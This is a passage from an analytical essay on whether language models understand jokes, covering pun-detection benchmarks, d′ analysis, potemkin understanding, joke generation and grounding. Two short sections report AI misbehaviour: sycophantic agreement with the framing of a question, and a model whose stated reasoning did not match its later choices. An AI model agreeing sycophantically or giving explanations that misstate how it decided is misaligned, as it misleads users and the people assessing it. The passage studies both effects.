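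### Jokes written for the occasion

Defenders of the models can reply that PaLM and the chatbot Hinton tried also explained jokes written to test them. This is a good answer to the claim that models only repeat what they have read, but neither demonstration was scored.

In *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024), researchers asked models to make funny texts serious by changing a few words. They acknowledge that the models may have memorized some of the English headlines in the test. But GPT-4 also did well with tweets that mixed English and Hindi, and it could not have copied those answers because no pairs of funny and serious versions existed online. Even so, it may not have needed to understand the jokes, since the researchers suggest that language models are naturally good at replacing an unexpected word with a more probable one.

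A newly written joke can also be adapted from an old one, whether by a person or a model. When Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke about physics students, it told one about a student who broke up with a lab partner because there was "no chemistry". They traced it to an existing joke about a physics teacher and a biology teacher.

A model is very unlikely to be reciting an explanation when the joke is new, but it could still be using a template. Take the joke "Old cartographers never die, they just lose their bearings." Even if nobody has written it before, a model trained on enough similar jokes about other jobs could predict that the last few words will contain a pun on the job. A model that relies on this template may explain a pun even when there isn't one, as in "Old cartographers never die, they just lose their umbrellas."

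## Testing with puns that have been broken

Jentzsch and Kersting did not count how often ChatGPT explained a joke that had no point. To count these mistakes, researchers need many sentences that look like puns but aren't.

Zangari and Marcuzzo built two collections of this kind and tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on them, including GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models had to decide whether each text was a pun, and in some versions they also had to name the two words behind it and give their meanings. Most of the scores therefore measure recognition rather than explanation. But a model that can work out what a pun depends on should also be able to tell when a text isn't a pun.

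### Plain sentences in the form of a pun

The first collection, PunnyPattern, uses six patterns that often occur in English puns:

- "Old … never die, they just …"
- "I used to be …, but …"
- "She was only a …'s daughter, but …"
- "Doctor, doctor …"
- "When the …"
- remarks by a man called Tom, such as "'I've been to a film festival in Southern France,' said Tom cannily"

In the test portion of the standard pun collection, 171 of the 173 texts containing one of these patterns were puns. A program could therefore classify nearly all of them correctly from the pattern alone. To remove this shortcut, Zangari and Marcuzzo assembled 100 puns and 100 plain sentences for each pattern. For example, "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" is a pun, and "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic" is not.

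Precision, the share of texts labeled as puns that actually are puns, fell by 15 to 21 percentage points for all seven models compared with the standard collection. GPT-4o's fell from 97.9 to 79.7 percent, and DeepSeek-R1's from 85.4 to 69.5 percent.

A model that made mistakes at the same rate on both tests would still have lower precision on PunnyPattern, because puns make up only half of it, compared with 58 percent of the standard test. This difference accounts for about 4 of the 16 points that DeepSeek-R1 lost, but less than one of the 18 that GPT-4o lost. The published scores imply that GPT-4o mistook about 2 percent of the non-puns in the standard test for puns, and about 25 percent of the non-puns in PunnyPattern.

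Some patterns misled the models much more than others. The models often mistook non-puns for puns when the sentences used "Old … never die", "I used to be" or "Doctor, doctor", but they classified sentences beginning with "When the" more reliably. That may be because many ordinary sentences also begin with "When the", while hardly anyone writes "Old bankers never die" except to make a joke. With sentences about Tom, the models both missed real puns and mistook non-puns for puns.

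GPT-4o scored highest on PunnyPattern, but it had also written the plain sentences, which the researchers then checked. Those sentences may have been unusually easy for it to classify, so its lead over the other models is less certain than the general fall in precision.

### Four ways to break a pun

The plain sentences in PunnyPattern make sense. The second collection, PunBreak, mostly consists of sentences that nearly work as puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo took 200 puns, half based on two senses of one word and half on two words that sound alike, and replaced the word that carried the pun in four ways. One of the sound-alike puns, "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", plays on "dragon" and "drag on". The table shows the replacements for this pun and for a pun on two senses of one word, "'Consult an investment broker' was Tom's stock answer."

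| Replacement | For "dragon" | For "stock" | Broken puns GPT-4o rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word close in meaning to the printed word | wyvern | routine | 37% |
| A word close to the other meaning | prolong | equity | 59% |
| Nonsense that sounds similar | brag gone | stork | 33% |
| A random word | tick | yawn | 58% |

No other model did better overall than GPT-4o. It correctly rejected 99 percent of a separate set of unrelated sentences, so it wasn't labeling everything as a pun.

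The differences between the rows suggest that GPT-4o was responding to more than the form of the sentence. A wyvern is a kind of dragon, so it fits in a fairy tale, and GPT-4o accepted such replacements more often than random words. It accepted similar-sounding nonsense most often. But it also accepted about 42 percent of the sentences with a random word, which resembled puns mainly in the words before the replacement.

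### Telling puns apart and being ready to see them

A model may score low on broken puns because it can't tell them from real puns, or because it can tell them apart fairly well but answers "pun" in unclear cases. Psychologists face the same problem when they test whether people can hear faint tones, since a person who always answers "yes" will be right whenever there is a tone, even if they can't hear it.

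The hit rate is the share of real puns that a model labels as puns, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-puns that it labels as puns. Measuring both makes it possible to detect a model that labels every sentence as a pun, because both rates would be 100 percent.

A measure called d′, or d-prime, combines the two rates. It rests on the assumption that every sentence seems more or less like a pun to the model, and that the model answers "pun" when this impression passes some threshold. The impressions follow one bell curve for puns and another, of the same width, for non-puns. The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is

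d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model that cannot tell puns from non-puns has a d′ of 0, wherever it sets its threshold.

Zangari and Marcuzzo do not report d′, but their figures are enough to calculate it. When GPT-4o had to name the two words behind each pun, its hit rate on the 200 original puns was 92.8 percent. Its false-alarm rate, averaged over the four kinds of broken pun, was 53.5 percent. So

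d′ = z(0.928) − z(0.535) = 1.46 − 0.09 = 1.37

GPT-4o could therefore partly distinguish puns from broken puns, but it was heavily biased towards answering "pun". A threshold midway between the two curves would have removed this bias and improved its accuracy, but GPT-4o would still have misclassified about a quarter of the puns and a quarter of the broken puns.

The prompt affected GPT-4o's tendency to answer yes much more than its ability to tell puns from non-puns. When the researchers asked whether a text contained a pun, with no definition or examples, the model's hit rate was 99.2 percent and its false-alarm rate was 83 percent. That gives a d′ of 1.44, almost the same as before. The longer prompt, which included a definition and six examples and required two words, prevented many false alarms but led the model to miss more puns.

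The size of d′ also depends on the kind of non-pun in the test. The next table shows GPT-4o's results on five collections with the longer prompt. Where necessary, the rates were calculated from the published scores.

| The non-puns in the test | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly proverbs and other kinds of joke | 79% | 2% | 2.8 |
| Free rewordings of the 128 newly collected puns | 92% | 19% | 2.2 |
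| Puns with one word of the context changed | 88% | 23% | 1.9 |
| Plain sentences in a familiar pattern (PunnyPattern) | 88% | 25% | 1.9 |
| Puns with the pun word replaced (PunBreak) | 93% | 54% | 1.4 |

GPT-4o's sensitivity falls by half from the top row to the bottom, so a high score on the standard collection is a poor guide to how a model handles near misses. Still, any task gets harder as the wrong answers resemble the right ones more closely. A person who can always tell a violin from a drum may not be able to tell it from a viola, but that doesn't mean they couldn't really tell it from a drum.

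Comparing d′ also changes the ranking of the models. DeepSeek-R1 rejected only 28 percent of the broken puns, far fewer than GPT-4o, but it recognized 99.8 percent of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.3. With a hit rate so close to 100 percent, a few errors can change d′ substantially. If DeepSeek-R1 had missed two of the 200 puns, its d′ would have been about 1.8, still higher than GPT-4o's. It appears to have been better than GPT-4o at telling the sentences apart and also much more biased toward answering "pun".

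Cardiff University's *Why the long interface?* (2025), a press release about the study, overlooks this distinction. In it, Mohammad Taher Pilehvar, one of the researchers, says that the models' success rate on unfamiliar puns can drop to 20 percent, "much worse than the 50% you'd expect from random guessing". But the sets of broken puns contain no real puns, so a model can score low on them just because it tends to answer "pun". Gemini 2.0, for example, rejected about 19 percent of the broken puns and recognized 97 percent of the real ones. Its d′ was about 1.0, which is poor but better than guessing.

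### Explanations of puns that weren't there

A model's error rate doesn't show what it identified as the pun, so Zangari and Marcuzzo hired five students, all native English speakers, to examine the explanations for 80 false alarms from each of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. An explanation could contain more than one kind of mistake.

| Mistake in the explanation | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
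|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else in the sentence supports one of the meanings | 66 | 49 | 50 |
| The two words neither sound nor look alike | 50 | 39 | 27 |
| A word does not have the meaning given for it | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| The two meanings are nearly the same | 2 | 3 | 2 |

One model explained "Long fairy tales have a tendency to wyvern" as a play on "wyvern" and "wizen", which means to become dry. It defined both words correctly, but the sentence contains nothing about drying out, and the students saw no similarity between the two words. GPT-4o read "Those who make magnets can be quite charming" as a pun on being attractive and using magic. The sentence does not mention magic, and replacing "charming" with "attractive" would have made it a pun.

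These mistakes are good evidence of pattern matching. The models gave two meanings, as explanations of puns usually do, but often the rest of the sentence did not support both.

The models could also recognize a real pun without identifying what made it one. Zangari and Marcuzzo compared the two words a model named with the two in their own notes. For the puns GPT-4o correctly recognized, it named an average of 1.5 to 1.8 of the two words, depending on the collection and the prompt. Some of the hits used to calculate d′ therefore came with a wrong or incomplete reason.

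The students' judgments can also be questioned. One broken pun is a question about whether a computer-literate dog's bark would be worse than his octet. DeepSeek-R1 explained it as a play on "octet", a group of eight bits, and "bite". According to the published analysis, nothing in the sentence supports either meaning, but the sentence mentions computer literacy, a dog and a bark. The explanation's actual fault is that "octet" doesn't sound like "bite", unlike "byte", the word it evidently replaced. In a pilot round, the students agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

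### Agreement with the question

Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that some false alarms come from sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. People who rate chatbots' answers often prefer agreeable ones, and training on those ratings could teach a model to find a pun whenever someone asks about one.

Xu and colleagues tested something close to this in 2024. They asked eight models whether texts were puns, using one prompt that leaned slightly towards "pun" and another that leaned towards "non-pun". For puns on a single word, GPT-3.5 Turbo's false-alarm rate was 78 percent with the first prompt and 27 percent with the second. Its hit rate also fell, from 99 to 85 percent. The wording changed how readily the model called a text a pun, but hardly changed its ability to tell puns from non-puns (d′ was about 1.6 with the first prompt and 1.7 with the second).

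GPT-4 Turbo's false-alarm rate varied much less, from 37 percent with the first prompt to 32 percent with the second, and adding a definition and examples reduced the difference to one percentage point. The tendency to agree with the question was therefore a large problem for some models and a small one for others. It also does not fully explain the results on PunBreak, where the prompts were neutral and GPT-4o easily rejected unrelated sentences.

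A direct test of the sycophancy theory would compare each chatbot with its base model, the version that has only learned to predict text. A commenter on *The Last Laugh*, a LessWrong post about humor as a benchmark, asks for something similar in humor tests generally, arguing that they otherwise measure the damage done by later training. Zangari and Marcuzzo did not make this comparison, so they could not show where the leaning towards "pun" came from.

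### Repairing a garbled joke

If a friend tells a familiar joke and gets the last word wrong, most listeners work out what the friend meant. A model may do the same. GPT-4o explained the broken pun "German sausage jokes are just the sausage" by pairing "the sausage" with "the wurst", which appears only in the original pun, so it had evidently recovered that original. DeepSeek-R1's answer about the dog's octet also looks like a repair, since it restored half of the missing pun.

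This kind of repair is a mistake on the test but not necessarily a failure of comprehension. To supply "wurst", GPT-4o had to identify the word the joke needed. It might have inferred the word from the sentence or recalled the original pun, and Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that the models had probably encountered many of the puns before. If GPT-4o recalled the original, the mistake is further evidence of recall, which counts against P2 for a different reason.

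Readers have to repair sound-alike puns even when the puns are intact. Someone who reads "I bought a boat because it was for sail" has to recognize that "for sail" is not the usual phrase and supply "for sale". The reader can get from "brag gone" to "drag on", or even to "dragon", in the same way. The sentence fails as a pun because "brag gone" makes no sense in a remark about fairy tales. To reject it, a model has to make the repair and then notice that the printed words add no meaning of their own.

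The prompts did not explain how to treat such cases. The three non-puns among the six examples were two proverbs and a joke about a dead man's wallet, and none was a damaged pun. One of the three puns was about a whistling fisherman who was always out of "tuna", which only roughly sounds like "tune". The examples could reasonably suggest a loose standard for what counts as a pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo mention that including examples of broken puns might reduce the false alarms, but they did not try this.

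Some mistakes cannot be explained as repairs of the original pun. "Wizen," for example, does not restore the play on "dragon" and "drag on." Counting how many explanations recovered the original pun and how many invented a new one would separate careless reading from poor reading, but the published error categories combine them.

### Tokens and sound

A language model receives a sentence as a series of numbers, not as letters or sounds. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and gives each one a number. The numbers for "sail" and "sale" are no more related than the numbers for "sail" and "boat". The model therefore has to learn indirectly which words sound alike, from rhymes, misspellings, pronunciation guides and puns.

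This probably explains some of the mistakes. GPT-4o paired words that neither sounded nor looked alike in 50 of its 80 false alarms. In a survey of the field, Loakman and colleagues note that programs for writing tongue twisters work better when given explicit information about sounds, which suggests that ordinary text does not supply enough of it.

Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in explanations of real puns. An explanation of "Life is a puzzle, look here for the missing peace" has to mention "piece", which is not in the text. Three annotators checked whether explanations of 100 sound-alike puns mentioned both the pun word and the word it sounds like.

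| Who explained the puns | Named the printed word | Named the missing word |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 90% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 55% |
| Gemini Pro | 89% | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 11% |

The better models came close to the human explanations, so the use of tokens does not prevent a model from learning a good deal about sound. GPT-4o's results also suggest that it had some access to sound. Similar-sounding nonsense misled it more often than random words did, so it almost certainly detected the similarity, though it may have detected the spelling instead, since "stork" also looks like "stock". In the collection where one word of the context had changed, it also recognized 93 percent of the sound-alike puns but only 80 percent of those based on a single word.

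Weak access to sound also doesn't explain the mistakes with puns on a single word. Rejecting "'Consult an investment broker' was Tom's routine answer" as a pun requires only the knowledge that "routine" has no financial meaning.

### The missing human scores

All these results would be easier to interpret if we knew how people do on the same sentences, but Zangari and Marcuzzo did not ask people to sort puns from broken puns. The five students who examined the explanations were told beforehand that the texts were not intended to contain puns, and were asked to judge "how wrong the AI agent's answers are". Several still marked a few of the texts as possible puns.

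A broken pun can keep some of its humor. In one text, a crow in a telephone booth had no money and had to make "a collect squawk". The booth suggests a call and the crow suggests a squawk, so the last word still connects two ideas. By a strict definition it isn't a pun, because "squawk" and "call" don't sound alike, but a reader in a hurry might accept it as one. Zangari and Marcuzzo concede that their collections may contain accidental puns and that people disagree about what counts as a pun.

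Patients with right-hemisphere damage make a similar mistake when they choose nonsensical punchlines, but it is unclear how often healthy readers would make it. Both Kao and colleagues and Mayerhofer and Schacht asked readers how funny spoiled jokes were, but didn't ask whether they were puns.

Some experiments on people mix jokes with nonsense, but the nonsense can be much easier to reject than a broken pun. *The Relationship between Semantic Joke and Idiom Comprehension in Adolescents* describes a test with 30 jokes, 30 literal sentences and 30 nonsense sentences, all in Hebrew. In one of the nonsense sentences, Ashley comes back from a bike ride, drinks chocolate and eats a wave. This doesn't resemble a pun, so a person who rejects it might still accept "Long fairy tales have a tendency to wyvern".

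Human scores also depend on how the test is given. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* repeats an earlier experiment in which people had done reasonably well on deliberately tricky sentences. People again did reasonably well when they could look back and forth between the statements and the question, but their accuracy fell below that of several models when the question came straight after the statements, which made rereading harder. People sorting broken puns at a glance might likewise do much worse than people with time to look for the second meaning.

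Even if people did better than the models, they might not have done so by looking for a second meaning. In *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) warn psychologists that people's answers may reflect how predictable the words are and not the ability that an experiment is supposed to measure. The same warning applies to PunBreak, because "tick" is a very unlikely word after "Long fairy tales have a tendency to", and a reader or a model could reject the sentence just because it is odd. Unless the replacement is about as predictable as the original pun word, a correct rejection is weak evidence of comprehension.

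The models' probabilities may also contain information that is missing from their answers. Zangari and Marcuzzo examined the probabilities that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 gave to "yes" and "no". The models were very confident when they labeled a text as a pun and much less confident when they said it wasn't one. In the experiment with tricky sentences, an older model, Llama 2 70B, always gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. OpenAI's newer o1-mini and GPT-5 were right every time in their ordinary answers. Those sentences were not jokes, but the results are a good reason not to assume that models released after early 2025 would still mistake broken puns for real ones.

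## Getting a joke, explaining it and finding it funny

People who treat a correct explanation as a sign of understanding assume that anyone who can explain a joke has got it. They also rely on P3, the premise that understanding a joke consists only of working out what it turns on and doesn't require, for example, being amused. Ordinary cases involving people raise doubts about both assumptions.

### Four listeners

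Someone tells the joke about the banker who lost interest. A listener laughs but, when asked why, can only say that the man was a banker. Even so, she got the joke, because she would have looked puzzled if the man had been a teacher.

A student of English has memorized an explanation of the same pun for an exam. He writes down both meanings of "interest" and gets full marks. He would have written the same thing about the teacher, so his explanation isn't evidence that he got the joke.

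A classicist can explain why the Romans joked about how bad *ius verrinum* was. The phrase could mean either "Verres's justice" or "pork gravy", because *ius* meant both justice and gravy, and Verres, a corrupt governor of Sicily, had a name that also meant "boar". She has taught the joke for thirty years without smiling, but she understands it completely and knows that it would have failed if the governor's name had been Marcellus.

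The last guest at the dinner missed the punchline and laughs because everybody else does.

Changing the joke correctly shows whether each of the four people got it. Judging by explanations would give the wrong answer for the first guest and the student, and judging by laughter would do the same for the classicist and the last guest. A language model trained on many explanations could easily be like the student, able to explain a joke without getting it.

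### Correct definitions, wrong applications

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of why a test that works for people may fail for models. A few questions can show whether a person understands what a haiku is, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way.

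The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. Let f* be the correct way of applying the concept, and H the set of all the ways in which people apply it, rightly or wrongly. Then S is a keystone if, for every f in H,

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*

The guarantee covers only members of H. If a model misunderstands the concept in a way no person does, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still make mistakes elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were only facades.

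To look for it, they asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined 94.2 percent of the concepts correctly and then had to use the ones they had defined. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled in a missing line of a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

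After correctly defining a concept, the models still misjudged whether something was an example of it about 28 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also failed about 40 percent of the time when asked to write or edit an example. The paper reports the first figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticizes this doubling for making the numbers look bigger. But the post also halves the figures for writing and editing, although the paper had doubled only the classification figures. Its stronger objections are that a definition is a poor keystone even for people, since students often memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the experiment had no human scores for comparison. Still, the post says people would probably make fewer mistakes than the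 models did.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly answered the first objection by also requiring some correct classifications before crediting a model with passing the keystone. This improved later performance only modestly. But their standard for later performance was severe, since it required ten more correct answers. A model with 90 percent accuracy would meet it only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

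The results apply most directly to explanations that would fit many jokes. PaLM's account of the zebra and the umbrella was close to a definition of an anti-joke, and a model could give that definition and still misapply it. Similarly, GPT-4o had a definition of a pun in its prompt and still accepted about half of the broken puns. An explanation that names both senses of "interest" and points to "banker" is better evidence than a definition, because it applies the concept to a particular sentence.

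Another of their tests would be easy to adapt to jokes. The researchers had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did so about 2 percent of the time. A model could write some puns and near misses, then sort them in a later query. Consistent answers would not be enough to show understanding, because a model can apply the same mistaken idea of a pun both times.

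### Whether an explanation shows how the model reached its answer

An explanation can be correct, as P1 requires, without showing how the model arrived at it, which is what matters for P2. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) draws the usual distinction between plausible explanations, which sound reasonable to people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model made its decision. It cites earlier experiments in which features inserted into a prompt biased a model's written reasoning, which shows that the stated reasons do not always produce the answer.

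*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' accounts of their own decisions are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. It adds that asking a model for an explanation may change how it decides.

The most thorough recent measurements are more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose that a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model sees the decision and has to predict what the first will decide about a slightly different patient. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

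(accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 30 percent.

The scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of another model that gave the same answer, even a stronger one. The explanations therefore seem to contain some information about the model that an outsider could not supply.

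But between 5 and 15 percent of the time, an explanation misled all five models making predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to the principle it had stated.

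These experiments covered medical, business and moral decisions, but the same method would work for jokes. Suppose a model's explanation of the banker pun is that "banker" brings out the financial sense of "interest". An observer should then predict that the model will find no pun in the sentence about the teacher. If it does find one, "banker" probably affected its answer less than the explanation indicated.

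The laughing guest got the joke before anyone asked her to explain it. A language model may instead work the joke out while writing the explanation, because it writes one token at a time and each token influences the next. In that case there would be no earlier insight for the explanation to report, but the explanation would still contain the work that P2 requires, which counts in the models' favor.

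### Whether amusement is part of understanding

Frederic Friedel showed chess cartoons to several AI systems for ChessBase's *Does AI understand chess humour?* (2026). He wondered whether they found the jokes funny or just knew what people laugh at. He considered the experiments inconclusive, but many people share his suspicion that a system that just knew what people laugh at would be missing the point.

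The best argument for this view starts from the purpose of jokes, which is to amuse. Someone who follows every step of a joke but can't see why anybody would laugh has missed something, much like someone who understands every word of an insult but can't see why it hurts. Amusement may also help people find the point of a joke. If Hurley, Dennett and Adams are right that amusement rewards the discovery of a mistaken belief, listeners can also use it to identify which of a joke's many odd details matters. A listener who felt no amusement would need another way to distinguish the punchline from other oddities, such as a talking kangaroo.

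Conversely, people often understand jokes that don't amuse them. The classicist does, and so does anyone hearing a good joke for the tenth time. A person who takes offense at a joke has usually understood it. Some patients with damage to the right frontal lobe apparently understood jokes but showed no amusement.

Those who think amusement is part of understanding humor can reply that all these people have found other jokes funny. The classicist knows from experience the effect a pun is meant to have, even if this one no longer amuses her. A system that had never been amused would be more like a man color-blind from birth, who can learn that tomatoes and fire engines are red but seems to lack part of what other people understand by "red."

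This reply is persuasive about the word "funny", but it doesn't show that the system would fail to work out a joke. The color-blind man can still tell that a driver ran a red light, because he knows that red is the top lamp. Similarly, a system that feels no amusement could work out that the doctor's wife is inviting a lover, that her husband is away, and that people find such situations comic. It would have read the joke correctly despite lacking the experience. This objection therefore doesn't refute P3, as long as "understanding a joke" means comprehending its point and not also knowing what it is like to enjoy it.

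The idea that amusement helps people find the point of a joke can be partly tested. If feeling amused were the only way to tell what is funny, a system that feels no amusement should be bad at predicting what people will laugh at. Even people may have other ways to tell. Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, cite research on the arts in which ordinary judges relied on their feelings while experts paid attention to structure.

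### Predicting what people find funny

Hessel and colleagues had models match captions to cartoons and explain them, and also choose the better of two captions for the same cartoon. For the cartoon with the giant mugs, the choice was between "Can you please pass the cow?" and "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous". The researchers had filtered out obviously weak entries. In some pairs the better caption was a finalist chosen by the magazine's editors, and in others it was a favorite of the readers who rated the entries online. Guessing would score 50 percent.

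| Who chose | Agreed with the editors | Agreed with the readers |
|---|---|---|
| A model that saw only the captions | 64.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 in 2023, with descriptions of the cartoons | 68.2% | 73.3% |
| Three people, with the cartoons | 64.6% | 83.7% |

A reader has to know about the mugs to work out why the line about the cow is funny. Yet the model that was given only the captions predicted the editors' choices as well as the three people who could see the drawings. It had trained on captions from other contests, so it may have learned what kind of wording the editors like. A model can therefore score about 65 percent on the editors' choices without understanding the jokes. But that score doesn't show a lack of understanding either, since the three people presumably got most of the jokes and had different tastes from the editors. They did much better at predicting the readers' choices,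 either because those depend more on how well a caption fits the drawing or because the three had more ordinary tastes.

Vural and colleagues later trained a model to make these choices, in three stages:

1. The model continued its ordinary training on books, podcasts and discussions about how to caption cartoons.
2. It learned to imitate step-by-step analyses of cartoons. DeepSeek-R1 wrote these to a fixed plan, which was to describe the scene, find what is odd about it and look for the caption that makes sense of the oddity. In one analysis, a giant amoeba sits in an airplane seat, and the right caption complains that he should have bought two seats even if he is single-celled.
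3. The model practiced on cartoons and received a reward for choosing the right caption or, in the ranking task, the one people had preferred. If it chose correctly, it could earn more for reasoning that mentioned what was in the picture and for a good style, both of which another model judged.

The researchers used the same kind of ranking test as Hessel and colleagues, along with two others based on readers' ratings. One of these two paired a top-ten caption with one ranked between 1,000 and 1,009, and the other paired a caption ranked in the 30s with one ranked between 300 and 309.

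| Who chose | Ordinary ranking test | Top 10 or about 1,000th | About 30th or about 300th |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest model before training | 55.6% | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| The same model after training | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| Non-experts | 65.6% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| One expert | 100% | 60% | 40% |

On the ordinary test, the trained model beat the non-experts by more than ten points. But it had been rewarded every time it picked the caption people preferred, and the non-experts had no such practice, so some of its lead probably comes from knowing the audience better. The model also beat the non-experts at matching, and training had raised its score on that task from 56.0 to 69.3 percent. Knowing which captions are popular doesn't help with matching, so the model must have improved at something besides predicting taste.

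It is less clear that learning to reason about incongruity caused the improvement. Vural and colleagues attribute it mainly to the step-by-step analyses, but in their own results for the smallest model, the rewards alone helped more than the analyses alone. The analyses raised its matching score from 42.7 to 47.0 percent, the rewards raised it to 56.7 percent, and all three stages together raised it to 59.7 percent.

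The expert's scores are the clearest evidence that ranking measures taste as well as comprehension. The expert chose correctly every time on the ordinary test, so they almost certainly understood the captions on the hardest one too. Vural and colleagues suggest that experts value originality and craft, while a large audience prefers jokes with broader appeal. The low score may also be partly bad luck. All the expert's scores are multiples of 20 percent, which suggests there were few questions, and a person tossing a coin for ten questions would get four or fewer right more than a third of the time.

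Expertise does not always make someone a worse judge of captions. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) reports a test of five caption-contest experts on 100 pairs of captions, half of which compared a winner with a caption ranked 1,000th. Bob Mankoff, the former New Yorker cartoon editor who created the contest, did best and slightly outscored the researchers' trained model.

Predicting one person's choice is harder still. In the party game Cards Against Humanity, a player completes a sentence with whichever card seems funniest. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nearly 5,000 rounds from real online games, each with ten cards to choose from. The models picked the same card as the player only 13 to 18 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. Always choosing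 the card that was most popular overall, regardless of the sentence, would have scored 19 percent.

The models' disagreement with the players doesn't establish that they failed to understand the jokes, because only one person played each round and nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. Two friends who understand every card may still laugh at different ones. The more revealing result is that pairs of models chose the same card 21 to 45 percent of the time, more often than any of them agreed with the players. Part of the reason was unrelated to humor, since DeepSeek-V3.2 favored the third card in the list and Grok 4 the last. Four of the five models also chose jokes about the body much more often than people did.

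These results don't clearly show whether models find jokes funny. Models can predict a crowd's preferences better than chance and sometimes better than untrained people, so such predictions can evidently be made without amusement. But some of that success requires no comprehension, so it is not good evidence that the models have identified what makes a joke funny.

### Writing jokes

A model that can write good jokes may seem to understand them. *Jokes Aside* (2026) takes a model's ability to produce tailored versions of jokes as a strong sign that it has learned some mechanisms of humor.

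Models were already producing acceptable jokes in 2023. That October, Gorenz and Schwarz gave 105 Americans and ChatGPT 3.5 the same nine tasks, such as inventing a funny meaning for the letters "C.O.W." or naming a little-known room in the White House. Another 200 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 0 to 6, ChatGPT's jokes averaged 2.63 and the people's 2.20. ChatGPT did better than 63 to 87 percent of the people, depending on the task. However, both averages were below the midpoint of the scale, and the human jokes came from people paid $2.58 to fill in an online survey. In a second study, students found ChatGPT's satirical headlines about as funny as real ones from The Onion.

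A more recent contest made it harder to reuse old jokes. *MWAHAHA* (2025), part of SemEval's yearly language-processing competitions, required systems to write a joke about a given news headline or one containing two words that rarely occur together. People voted on pairs of jokes. *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes the system that came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 produced a total of 50 candidates. A separate program, trained on people's choices between pairs of jokes, picked the one the audience would probably like best.

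This design shows why a funny result is weak evidence of comprehension. Suppose that each candidate had only a one-in-twenty chance of being funny, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 50 was funny would still be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The selecting program doesn't have to understand the jokes either. It compares them on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline, and it learns the preferences of a specific audience. A version trained on Reddit votes predicted 83 percent of other Reddit choices but only 51 and 52 percent of the choices in two other collections, hardly better than guessing.

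Joke writing can also improve without any general increase in ability. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) found that a small model with special training in humor did as well as some far larger ones. But language models did the judging, and the researchers also found that no model judges humor reliably by default.

Readers can also find jokes that nobody intended. In Cards Against Humanity, a shuffled deck regularly deals a funny combination, and the player who notices it is the one who gets the joke. A model's jokes are much better than random, but a reader can similarly find a second meaning that played no part in producing the sentence. Asking the model to explain its own joke would help, although ChatGPT managed to explain even its pointless one about the cookie at the gym. Failure at writing jokes is no more informative than success, since most people who understand jokes perfectly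 well have never written a good one.

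## What it would mean for a machine to understand a joke

Another objection to P3 is that a language model might lack grounding as well as amusement. Grounding is the connection between words and the things, experiences or purposes they are about. A model trained on text has processed many descriptions of banks but has never used one. If understanding a joke requires grounding, a model could identify how every joke works and still not understand any of them.

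### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known version of this objection. Their argument has four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it. Bender and Koller treat it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a person can use the expression to get across. To understand an expression is to work out i from e.
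2. A language model learns only from form, such as the marks on a page.
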